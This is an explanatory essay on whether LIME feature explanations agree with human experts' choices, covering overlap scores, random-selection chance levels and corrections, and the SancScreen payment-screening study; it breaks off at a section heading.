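# Do LIME explanations pick out the features that human experts consider important, and do they do better than random selection?

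## What LIME returns and what it means to match an expert

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains single predictions of a machine-learning model. For one input, it returns a short list of the input's features, each with a weight for how strongly it pushed the prediction up or down. A feature can be a column in a table, a word in a text or a patch of an image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and illustrated it with a model that predicts flu. For one patient, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to judge whether the prediction rests on sensible grounds.

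LIME treats the model as a black box, using only its inputs and predictions, so it works on almost any model. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025 and catalogued nearly fifty modified versions. The modifications address complaints that LIME's explanations are not local enough, misrepresent the model, are hard to read, change from run to run or take too long. The field still has no standard way to evaluate these modifications. About half of the variants have no public code, and many authors compare their variant only with plain LIME, so it remains the usual reference point.

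The flu example suggests a simple test, which is to ask doctors which features matter for a case, run LIME on the model's prediction for the same case, and count the features that appear on both lists. Interpreting the count requires a random baseline, which is the score the same number of randomly chosen features would get, and a clear account of where each list came from.

### How LIME explains a row of a table

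Suppose a model estimates the probability of diabetes from a patient record with twenty columns, including age and blood glucose. With the default settings in the LIME package's documentation, the procedure works as follows.

1. LIME cuts each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It then creates 5,000 samples around the patient's row, picking a bin at random for every column and drawing a value from inside that bin.
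2. It sends every altered copy to the black-box model and records the predicted probability.
3. It rewrites each copy as a string of ones and zeros: one where the column stayed in the patient's own bin, zero where it moved. Copies with more zeros lie further from the patient and get less weight.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the black-box model's outputs from the ones and zeros. This simple stand-in is the local surrogate.
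5. It reports the K features with the largest weights, ignoring sign when it ranks them. K is 10 unless the user changes it.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the row, $\xi(x)$ is its explanation, $f$ is the black-box model, and $G$ is the class of simple models on offer. For linear models, $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, where $w_g$ holds the weights. The first term is the local loss, the surrogate's squared error with nearby copies counting for more:

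$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of altered copies, $z$ is a copy with its actual values, and $z'$ is the same copy written as ones and zeros. The closeness kernel $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks exponentially as the distance $D(x,z)$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. The paper uses a hard cap, so $\Omega(g)$ is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise.

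Nobody solves this exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues first choose K features with the Lasso, a regression method that drives most weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. By default, the LIME package instead fits a ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing any. It picks features by adding them one at a time if K is at most 6, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights in a fit on all features. A study that used the package's default settings therefore probably did not run the algorithm in the paper.

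*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives a formula for these weights. When there are many copies and the kernel is so wide that all of them count equally, a feature's weight is the model's average prediction over copies that keep the feature in its original bin, minus its average over copies that move it to another bin. A weight of 0.2 on "glucose in the top quartile" then means that the predicted probability is 0.2 higher on average when glucose is in that quartile than when it is not.

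The default kernel is fairly close to that limiting case. The package sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and its kernel, as Garreau and von Luxburg give it, has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator. A copy that differs from the patient in every column therefore has a weight of about 0.41, compared with 1 for an unchanged copy. A typical copy, with three quarters of its columns changed, has a weight of about 0.51. According to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), binning before sampling makes the copies resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and the closeness weights counterbalance this, though at these values they do so only weakly.

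Some of these details matter when comparing LIME's list with an expert's. LIME returns a range ("glucose above 140"), while an expert usually marks a column. Two patients whose values fall in the same quartiles get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if a clinical threshold lies between their values. The list also mixes evidence for and against the prediction, and an expert may have marked only the evidence for it. If a table has ten columns or fewer, the default list contains every column, so it always includes whatever the expert chose.

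### What changes for text and images

For text, LIME deletes words instead of redrawing values. By default it removes every occurrence of a word at once, so the explanation gives one weight per distinct word. For images, it cuts the picture into patches of similar colour (superpixels), then greys some of them out. The default cutting algorithm is quickshift, which *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) describes as grouping pixels by both colour and position.

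| Default setting | Table | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What LIME alters | bin of each column | presence of each word | visibility of each patch |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √columns | 25 | 0.25 |
| Features returned | up to 10 | up to 10 | all patches, with 5 in the standard display |

According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its width of 25 is equivalent to the other width of 0.25.

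Patches are the least natural of these units, since their borders come from neither the model nor the expert. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared LIME's regions with the image parts marked in a human reference. The match varied strongly with the algorithm used to cut the image into patches, and quickshift matched worst.

### Two ways to bring in experts

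In one design, experts mark the important features of a case before they see any explanation. The marked features are the expert feature set, and in text the marked words or passages are called rationales. In the other design, experts look at LIME's output and grade it, for example on a scale from "unreasonable" to "reasonable". Knab and colleagues found that many papers on LIME variants include user surveys of this second kind, but that there is no standard procedure for them. Sample sizes and tasks vary, and in some studies participants only pick the best of several explanations.

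Grading is easier to organise, but it probably inflates agreement. A grader only has to decide whether a listed feature could matter, which is a much weaker test than naming it unprompted. Someone who would never have written down "marital status" for a heart patient may think of a reason to include it once they see it listed. Graders can also easily overlook missing features, since they see only the ones LIME picked.

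Some evidence suggests that seeing an explanation changes which features people say a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions and asked how the algorithm told the animals apart. Twelve of the students mentioned snow before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

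This supports the worry about inflation only indirectly. The students were asked what the algorithm used, and their answers became more accurate. They had studied machine learning but were not experts on canids, and no group saw randomly chosen patches. The number who trusted the classifier also fell from 10 to 3, so people do not simply endorse whatever an explanation contains. Inflation is more likely with borderline features than with something as obvious as snow.

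A grading study could account for generous graders by mixing random feature lists in with LIME's and not telling the graders which is which. Generosity would then raise both scores, and the gap between them would still help indicate whether LIME does better than random selection. Without the random lists, there is no baseline for judging a high average grade.

Having experts mark the important features in advance raises two problems. First, experts think in terms that may not exist in the data. If a nephrologist writes "poor kidney function" and the table has a column for creatinine, somebody must decide whether that counts as a match. Second, the features experts mark depend on their instructions. They could be asked to mark what matters for the patient's true condition or what would justify the model's prediction, and these differ whenever the model is wrong.

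### Plausibility and faithfulness

Agreement with experts measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what people consider good reasons for the prediction. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the black-box model actually used. Knab and colleagues' evaluation criteria include two similar concepts, "coherence" (fit with the user's prior knowledge and expectations) and "correctness" (accuracy about the model's decision process). Of the two, LIME's objective rewards only correctness, since its local loss doesn't include human opinion.

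An example from the original LIME paper shows how an explanation can be faithful to a model without matching an expert's judgment. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. A theologian would not have marked any of these words as important, but there is good reason to think the classifier relied on such words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of religious and atheist web pages, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, while a version trained after many such features were manually removed reached 69.0%. An explanation listing "God", "Bible" and "belief" would have matched the theologian's judgment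 but hidden the classifier's reliance on header words.

### Three causes of a mismatch

When LIME's list of features differs from the expert's, LIME may have misrepresented the model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no combination of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for linear models on tabular data, default LIME gives weights proportional to the model's own coefficients and about zero for unused features, but they also found misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees.

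In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data with eight features and split it into six regions, each with a different rule that used three of the features to set the label. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions and missed those that determined the label at that point. These rules describe the data, and the forest may have learned something else. But when they sampled ten times closer to one of the points, LIME picked the locally active features, so the forest had evidently learned them and the default sampling had obscured them.

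In the original paper's own test, however, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that simple text models used. Sampling noise is also a problem, since rerunning LIME can change which features rank highest, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) stress in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*. The package also returns an R² value for how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. A low value is a warning that the explanation may be unreliable, but a high value shows only that the surrogate fits those copies well.

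A second possible cause is that LIME is right and the model relies on features the expert would not use, like the message headers or the snow. The mismatch then reveals something about the model, which is arguably the most useful thing an explanation can do. The model and the expert can also disagree when their important features match. Garreau and von Luxburg recall a model from earlier work that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because hospitals treated those patients fastest. A physician asked for the important features might well mark asthma, and LIME would list it too. Counting shared features would score this as a success, although the physician and the model disagree about whether asthma raises or lowers the risk.

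A mismatch can also arise because the expert's list is incomplete or wrong. People stop marking features once they have enough to justify a diagnosis, and they differ among themselves. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to strike out words in LIME's explanations that the newsgroup classifier should not use. Of about 200 words removed on average, at least half of the workers chose 174, but all of them chose only 68. Ribeiro and colleagues call this high agreement, and it was high enough for improving a classifier. It would be less reliable as an answer key, because an explanation's score could depend on whose list was used. These workers had only basic knowledge of religion, so we can't tell from these figures how far specialists would agree.

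A single overlap score cannot distinguish the three causes, and errors can cancel each other out. If a model relies on a header word but LIME wrongly returns "church" instead, agreement with the theologian increases.

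## The overlap score and what random selection would score

Suppose a clinician marks six of the twenty columns in a patient record as important, LIME lists five, and three columns appear on both lists. To judge whether three is a high overlap, we need a number to divide it by and an estimate of how many matches random selection would produce.

### Dividing the count

Let $d$ be the number of features, $m$ the size of the expert feature set, $k$ the length of LIME's list, and $X$ the number of features on both. Fractional overlap is $X$ divided by one of the two sizes. Dividing by $k$ gives precision, the share of LIME's list that the expert also marked. Dividing by $m$ gives recall, the share of the expert's list that LIME found. The Jaccard index divides by the size of the two lists merged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the clinician's case, with $d=20$, $m=6$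 and $k=5$, the scores are:

| Score | Formula | With 3 shared | Highest possible | Average for random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $X/k$ | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Recall | $X/m$ | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard | $X/(k+m-X)$ | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| F1 | $2X/(k+m)$ | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

The same explanation's agreement with the clinician is therefore 60% or 38%, depending on the formula. Recall cannot reach 1 because the explanation lists five features and the clinician chose six.

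No study seems to define the score under the name "fractional overlap", and similar names mean different things. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses "overlap" for the extent to which the rules in a rule set cover the same inputs or repeat each other's conditions. *LEMON* (2026), which proposes another local explanation method, uses "overlap ratio" for the share of an image patch's area that lies inside a marked region. *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers* (2023) reports a "percentage overlap" between the top 1% of pixels and regions that clinicians annotated in mammograms and chest X-rays. Because the top pixels are so few, the percentage depends heavily on whether the overlap is divided by the number of top pixels or by the size of the region. If the region fills a tenth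 of the image and contains all of the top pixels, the overlap is 100% of the top pixels but only 10% of the region.

The formal measure closest to the overlap score is "feature agreement". *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the number of features that two explanations share among their top $k$, divided by $k$. Replacing one explanation with an expert set of $k$ features turns this measure into fractional overlap, and precision and recall are then equal. The paper compares LIME and five other explanation methods with one another, without expert labels. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) also uses the top-$k$ overlap between explanation methods, but does not divide the count by $k$.

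*Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (Alquliti, Karafili and Kang, 2025) comes closer to a comparison with experts. It defines precision, recall and F1 as in the table, and applies them to systems that detect attacks in network traffic. Each class of attack has one fixed reference list, drawn from MITRE ATT&CK and D3FEND, two public catalogues of attack techniques and defences. The paper explains three models with SHAP rather than LIME and gives no random baseline.

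### The chance level

If someone picks $k$ of the $d$ features at random, each of the $m$ expert features has a $k/d$ chance of being among them, so the expected number of shared features is $km/d$. Dividing by $k$ gives an expected precision of $m/d$, and dividing by $m$ gives an expected recall of $k/d$. A longer explanation therefore has higher expected recall even when its features are chosen at random, but its expected precision stays the same.

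The full distribution is hypergeometric, the distribution for draws without replacement:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{m}{x}\binom{d-m}{k-x}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The numerator counts the lists with exactly $x$ expert features and $k-x$ others, and the denominator counts all possible lists. For the clinician's case there are 15,504 lists of five columns:

| Shared features | Number of lists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
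| 0 | 2,002 | 12.9% |
| 1 | 6,006 | 38.7% |
| 2 | 5,460 | 35.2% |
| 3 | 1,820 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 210 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.04% |

A random list shares 1.5 features with the clinician's on average. It shares three or more about 13% of the time, and four or more about 1.4% of the time. So one case with 60% precision is weak evidence that LIME does better than random selection.

Random selection scores much higher when a dataset has few features. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in explanations on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71. If an expert instead marked six features out of a hundred, five chosen at random would include three or more of them only about 0.1% of the time.

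A bare count is therefore hard to interpret. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) compared the top five features from several explanation methods with predictors suggested by health-care experts. In one dataset, SHAP's top five included at least three of the experts' predictors, and another method's included one. Three matches could be likely or very unlikely by chance, depending on how many columns the table has and how many predictors the experts suggested.

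The same arithmetic applies to Alquliti and colleagues' results. With five features, their deep neural network had a recall of 0.18 and their random forest 0.04. With forty features, these rose to 0.70 and 0.63. The usual release of their dataset, CICIDS2017, has 78 features. If the models used all of them, random selection would have a recall of about 0.06 with five features and 0.51 with forty. Two attack classes also had no features to match and scored zero, which would lower the chance level of any average that includes them. The random forest's 0.04 may therefore be no better than chance, while the neural network's 0.18 is about three times the chance level. With forty features, chance could account for most of the recall of both models.

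Jaccard scores need more care because the denominator changes with the number of shared features. Putting the expected number, 1.5, into the formula gives 0.158, while averaging the score over the whole distribution gives 0.169. For two lists of equal length $k$, $k/(2d-k)$ is a good approximation of the random score, and it reaches 1 when the lists include every feature. *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) warns that scores are inflated in this way when $k$ approaches the number of features.

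*What does LIME really see in images?* gives a random score for Jaccard. It compared LIME's top patches with those from integrated gradients, a method that uses the model's gradients, so no experts were involved. For images with 60 patches, it puts the random score at 0.05 for lists of five and 0.06 for lists of ten. The first figure is right (0.048), but the correct value for lists of ten is about 0.095. The mistake doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion, because the observed scores for lists of ten on photographs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, well above either value. However, it does affect comparisons between list lengths. One network scored 0.35 with five patches and 0.36 with ten, which looks like no change, but the random score had roughly doubled.

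### Correcting for chance

A common correction subtracts the expected score and rescales the result, so that random choice scores 0 on average and the best possible match scores 1:

$$C=\frac{X-km/d}{\min(k,m)-km/d}$$

With three shared features, the corrected value in the clinician's case is $(3-1.5)/(5-1.5)=0.43$. With four it is 0.71, and with one it is −0.14. Precision, recall and F1 all give the same corrected value, provided each is scaled to its own highest possible score. If LIME's list contains every column, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is appropriate because such a list can't be used to measure how well LIME selects features.

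Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, point out that statistics has long had corrections of this kind, such as the adjusted Rand index for comparing clusterings, but that medical imaging has not adopted them as standard. They studied models that use ultrasound video to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their study includes expert tracings of the left ventricle and a random baseline, but uses explanation methods other than LIME. Their overlap score is precision, the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the tracing, reported as a multiple of chance.

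Multiples of chance are easy to understand, but their maximum varies. A perfect match scores $d/\max(k,m)$ times chance, which is 3.3 in the clinician's case and would be 16.7 with a hundred columns. A multiple can also rank results differently from the rescaled score. Han and Kim report that one network's overlap was 4.20 times chance on adults and 4.71 times on children, with chance levels of 0.164 and 0.124. These figures give raw overlaps of 0.69 and 0.58, and rescaled scores of about 0.63 and 0.52, so the adult score is now the higher one. This reversal depends on the adult chance level, however. The raw overlaps for their other network imply a level nearer 0.14, which would make the two rescaled scores almost equal.

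Han and Kim also argue for measuring the chance level. They generated random maps, passed them through the same scoring steps, and averaged the results, rather than using the marked region's share of the image area, as is usual. The two can differ because scoring steps can change the effective size of the region. Han and Kim scored on a coarse 7 × 7 grid, where a cell counted as marked once more than 20% of its area lay inside the tracing. They add that real maps have spatial structure even when they carry no information about the input. Clumping alone would not shift the average, since $km/d$ requires only that every cell has the same chance of selection. However, a map that favours the centre of the frame will score above $km/d$ whenever the organ is in the centre.

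Overlap measures only how plausible an explanation is, even when the chance level is measured well. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with scrambled pixels from elsewhere in the scan and recorded how much each prediction changed. In 62% of cases for one of their networks, replacing either the ventricle or the area the explanation highlighted made no real difference to the prediction. The explanations in those cases still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times chance, slightly below the network's overall figure of 3.55.

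### Averages over many cases

Studies usually report an average over many cases, which should show whether three shared features was luck. If features are chosen at random, the number shared in the clinician's example has a standard deviation of about 0.91. Across 100 independent cases, the average has a standard error of 0.09, so an average of 2.0 shared features would be more than five standard errors above the expected 1.5.

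Now suppose that the clinicians mark the same six columns for every patient, and LIME returns the same five columns every time. The study then contains one comparison repeated a hundred times. A random draw of five columns shares two or more with the clinicians' six 48% of the time, so random selection would average 2.0 or more in almost half of such studies. Something close to this can easily happen in practice. Clinicians tend to follow the same guidelines for every patient with a given condition, and if a model relies heavily on a few columns, LIME will return much the same columns for every patient.

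Most studies probably fall between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the chance scores of two cases, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.1$, a hundred cases are worth about nine. In Alquliti and colleagues' design, all cases of one attack class share a reference list, so thousands of network records would still test the explanations against only a handful of lists.

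A random baseline can account for this dependence in two ways. The first is to shuffle the column names, apply the same shuffle to all of LIME's lists, recompute the average, and repeat with new shuffles many times. Each shuffle preserves how much LIME's lists repeat from patient to patient and breaks only their link with the experts' choices. If LIME's list and the expert list are each the same for every patient, this gives the correct answer of 48%. The second is to keep the column names and swap the expert lists between patients. If LIME's lists match each patient's own expert list no better than another patient's, LIME may have found generally important columns, but there is no evidence that it explains individual predictions. A study should ideally do both, because LIME could pass the first test and fail the second.

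The explanations in a study are also often dependent because they all come from one trained network. Han and Kim retrained the same network three times with different random starting points. Its accuracy barely changed, but its average overlap ranged from 0.46 to 0.52. A study of one network can't rule out variation of that size, however many cases it includes.

LIME's own sampling adds noise within each case. *S-LIME* (2021) explained one prediction of a random forest on breast cancer data 100 times, taking the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and the others varied considerably. The paper did not compare these lists with expert choices, but the overlap score for that case would have depended partly on which run was used. Averaging the overlap over several runs reduces this noise. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a test, at a chosen confidence level, of whether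 the observed top $K$ features are the true top $K$. Neither method makes the cases more independent of one another, and rerunning LIME 100 times on ten patients still gives a sample of only ten patients.

### Harder baselines than uniform choice

Uniform random choice is the easiest baseline to beat, because it ignores everything known about the features. LIME could beat it by avoiding columns that nobody would ever consider, such as a record number. More demanding baselines give features unequal chances of selection. If a baseline picks feature $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of shared features is the sum of $p_i$ over the expert feature set:

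$$E[X]=\sum_{i\in M}p_i$$

where $M$ is the expert feature set. Uniform choice is the special case in which every $p_i$ equals $k/d$.

In text, frequent words are more likely to match the annotators' highlights by chance. LIME gives one weight to each distinct word, while annotators often highlight whole passages, so a word that occurs ten times has more chances to fall inside a highlighted passage than a word that occurs once. A baseline that picks words in proportion to their frequency will therefore often match highlighted text better than one that picks each distinct word with equal probability. LIME might also score higher by favoring frequent words, even if it doesn't identify which passages matter.

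Weighting random selection by word frequency can also lower its score, because the most common words are function words such as "the" and "of". If annotators mark only individual content words, a frequency-weighted baseline does badly, and a fairer one removes these stopwords before choosing. Suppose a document has 100 distinct words, half of them stopwords, and an annotator marks 10 content words. Choosing uniformly from all the words has an expected precision of 10%, and choosing only from content words has one of 20%. LIME at 15% would beat the first baseline and lose to the second. This could happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a newsgroup post about religion, recording six words per run, and found that many of the frequently selected words were uninformative. A stopword list would have removed at least some of them.

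For tables, the most revealing baseline is probably one fixed list of features for every case. The list could contain the columns that experts marked most often in a separate set of cases, or those with the largest average weight in the model. Suppose clinicians mark glucose, body mass index, age and blood pressure in 90% of diabetes cases. A fixed list of those four columns plus any fifth would share at least 3.6 features with the clinician's list on average. LIME might average 3.0, twice the chance level, and still do worse than a list that is the same for every patient. Researchers should choose the fixed list without looking at the test cases, because otherwise the baseline has an unfair advantage.

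An untrained model provides another baseline. *More Than Words* (2021) compares explanations of the same text from a trained and an untrained model. High overlap between the two is a warning sign, because it means the explanation hardly depends on what the model learned. To extend this to agreement with experts, one would run LIME on both models and score each list of features against the expert feature set. Any agreement in the untrained case must come from the input, the model's architecture or LIME's procedure. Models with no untrained state, such as random forests, can be trained on shuffled labels instead.

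Beating uniform random selection suggests that LIME's lists contain some information about what experts mark. Beating a fixed list suggests that this information is specific to the individual case, and beating an untrained model suggests that it comes from training. The agreement between two experts gives a rough upper reference point for any explanation's score.

### Rank, sign, weight and substitutes

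Overlap treats each list as a set, so it ignores LIME's ranking of the features and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods in their work. For 21 of them, the set of top features was the most critical information, which supports starting with overlap. But 18 also paid close attention to the order of the top features, and 19 to the direction of each feature's effect.

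Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into stricter measures. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position on both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if its effect has the same sign in both explanations, and signed rank agreement requires both. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs, from a chosen set, that both explanations put in the same order. For a random ordering, expected rank agreement is $1/d$ whatever the list length, and expected pairwise rank agreement is one half. With random signs, expected sign agreement is half of feature agreement. Rank agreement was lower on a credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS with seven, and they suggest that the larger number of possible rankings may be the reason. The chance level does fall, from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on the credit dataset, so raw scores on the two are not directly comparable.

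Scoring signs requires experts to mark the direction of each feature as well as its importance, which would catch disagreements like the one over asthma and pneumonia. Scoring ranks requires them to put features in order, and they may have no firm view on whether the fourth matters more than the fifth. If experts rate every feature on a scale, as in the SancScreen data, distances between ratings and weights can replace overlap. Goldwasser and Hooker note that LIME's features can also be ranked in more than one way, such as by the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value or by the order in which features enter the Lasso fit.

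Size of weight matters most when one feature dominates. In an example from *LEMON*, a model predicted oedema, a build-up of fluid, with a probability of 0.977. Among the words in the patient's notes, "edema" had a weight of 29.66, "followup" 0.18, "pulmonary" 0.14 and a full stop 0.10. If an expert had marked "edema" and "pulmonary", the precision of this four-item list would be 50%, although nearly all the weight is on a word the expert chose. *LEMON* includes a measure that addresses this for images. It computes the share of each patch that lies inside the marked region, then averages those shares using the patches' weights:

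$$\text{weighted precision}=\frac{\sum_j w_j r_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of patch $j$ and $r_j$ is its share inside the region. Applied to the four words, with $r_j$ equal to 1 for marked words and 0 for the rest, it gives 99%. The paper pairs it with coverage, the share of the marked region that the top patches include, because a single well-placed patch could otherwise earn a perfect score. Weighting has a cost when comparing methods, however. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that the importance values from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

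Correlated features are harder to deal with. A nephrologist might mark creatinine while LIME lists the estimated filtration rate, which laboratories calculate from creatinine. Set overlap counts this as a complete miss, though the two columns carry almost the same information. Whether it should count as a miss depends on what the explanation is for. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* notes that a method that accounts for dependence between features can give high importance to a feature with little direct effect if it is highly correlated with a feature that has a large effect. Such a feature could be a reasonable match for an expert thinking about the disease but mislead an engineer who wants to know which column the model uses.

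None of the measures above gives credit for substitutes. One remedy is to group closely related columns before scoring and count a match whenever both lists include a column from the same group. The chance level then has to be recalculated. If twenty columns form twelve groups, and the expert's marks cover five of them and LIME's list covers four, then four groups chosen at random would include 1.7 of the expert's groups on average, an expected precision of 42% instead of the original 30%. The groups also have to be set before anyone sees the two lists, using medical knowledge or correlations in the training data, because someone who has seen both lists can group the columns to turn almost any near miss into a match.

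## Tests on records whose features experts rated

Researchers have compared LIME with expert judgment on bank payments, pneumonia patients and breast-cancer treatments, but none of these comparisons included randomly chosen features. *SancScreen* (Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) had specialists rate every feature of a payment. *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes* (Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues, 2019) showed physicians LIME's explanations and asked whether they agreed. *Can We Trust Explanation!* (Shah, ten Teije and Volders, 2025) checked LIME and SHAP against a treatment guideline.

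| Study | Cases | Features compared | Source of expert judgment | Experts saw LIME's output first | Random arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobs and colleagues | 753 payments | all 19 | sanctions specialists, number not given | no | no |
| Tajgardoon and colleagues | 40 patients | 6 of 41 | 3 physicians | yes | no, but 10 fabricated explanations |
| Shah and colleagues | number not given | 6 named in the guideline | written guideline | no | no |

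For the payments and the guideline, the papers give enough detail to work out roughly what random explanations would score.

### Bank payments rated feature by feature

Banks screen international payments for breaches of sanctions, and the models in SancScreen decide whether to stop a payment or let it through. Fourteen of the 19 features are yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a name matches the bank's reference data. The other five are numbers, such as how many countries the payment involves. The specialists rated each feature from −3 (a strong reason to stop the payment) to +3 (a strong reason to let it through), with zero for an uninformative feature. Their ratings explain the correct decision, so if a model gets a payment wrong, its explanation is compared with reasons for the opposite decision. The paper does not report how closely the specialists agreed.

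Jakobs and colleagues trained a random forest and a small neural network on other payments, then explained their predictions with eight configurations of explanation methods. They applied LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP to both models. KernelSHAP is a form of SHAP that, like LIME, fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input. One version replaces a removed feature with zero, and the other replaces it with values from the training data. They also applied two versions of TreeSHAP to the forest, and DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and expected gradients to the network.

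They measured the distance between explanations and ratings in three ways. Spearman's footrule ranks the features from the strongest reason to stop to the strongest reason to let go, and adds up the differences in rank. Cosine distance compares the two sets of numbers while ignoring their overall scale. The third measure, built on Hamming distance, checks only whether each feature is positive, negative or zero in both. These are LIME's places when the methods are ordered by median distance, closest to the specialists first:

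| Model | Footrule | Cosine | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4th of 5 | 5th of 5 | 3rd of 5 |
| Neural network | 6th of 6 | 6th of 6 | 4th of 6 |

LIME ranked last on cosine distance for the network, but it was close to a tie with KernelSHAP with training data. The difference between them was the only one in the comparison that was not statistically significant at the 1% level.

### What a random explanation would score on SancScreen

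A method can come last in this table and still do much better than chance. The paper shows the distances as box plots without printing the medians, but the chance level follows from the formulas. For $d$ features, with ranks $r_i$ from the explanation and $s_i$ from the specialists, the normalised footrule distance is

$$D=\frac{1}{\lfloor d^2/2\rfloor}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|r_i-s_i|$$

If neither ranking has ties and one is random, the expected sum is $(d^2-1)/3$. With 19 features, the expected sum is 120 and the divisor is 180, so a random ranking has an expected distance of 0.67.

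Ties in the ratings lower this figure. Jakobs and colleagues give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, and rating 19 features on a seven-point scale must produce ties. If a specialist rated every feature zero, all 19 would share rank 10, and a random ranking would have an expected distance of 90/180, or 0.5. With real ratings, the expected distance falls between 0.5 and the figure without ties. The paper also scales cosine distance from 0 to 1, and an explanation with random signs has an expected cosine distance of 0.5.

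Ties also create a less obvious problem. In an invented example, a specialist rates three features of a payment +1, +2 and +3, three others −1, −2 and −3, and the remaining 13 zero. Many features in the real data also have a median rating of zero.

| Explanation | Footrule | Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| Random order and random signs | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Correct order and signs for the six rated features, no weight exactly zero | 0.23 | 0.46 |
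| Zero for every feature | 0.27 | 0.21 |

A blank explanation scores nearly as well on the footrule as one that gets all six informative features right, and far better on Hamming distance. A method could therefore beat random explanations by a wide margin just by returning many zeros, so the test needs a blank baseline as well as a random one.

This probably helped the configurations that did best. KernelSHAP with zeros and integrated gradients both compare the payment with an all-zero baseline, an imaginary payment in which every feature is zero. An indicator that is already zero can't change in that comparison, so its weight is exactly zero, and the specialists may well have rated many absent indicators as uninformative. Jakobs and colleagues suspect that this baseline is the main cause of the good results. LIME's default regression rarely gives a listed feature a weight of exactly zero.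 But that can't fully explain LIME's position, because KernelSHAP with training data doesn't use the all-zero baseline either, and its median was closer to the specialists than LIME's in all six comparisons, including the near-tie.

The data and code are public, so anyone could add the missing comparison with chance by shuffling the feature names in LIME's explanations and recomputing the distances. Until someone does, the best hint that the explanations beat chance comes from correlations across payments. For three features (matches on an account, matches classed as "other" and one feature the bank keeps secret), the weights from nearly every method correlated strongly with the specialists' ratings. Neither random explanations nor an explanation that was the same for every payment would show this pattern. But these are only three of the 19 features, and all three may be easy cases. Jakobs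 and colleagues note that these indicators almost always have the same value, so the rare exceptions probably stand out to both specialists and models.

### Two features on which models and specialists parted ways

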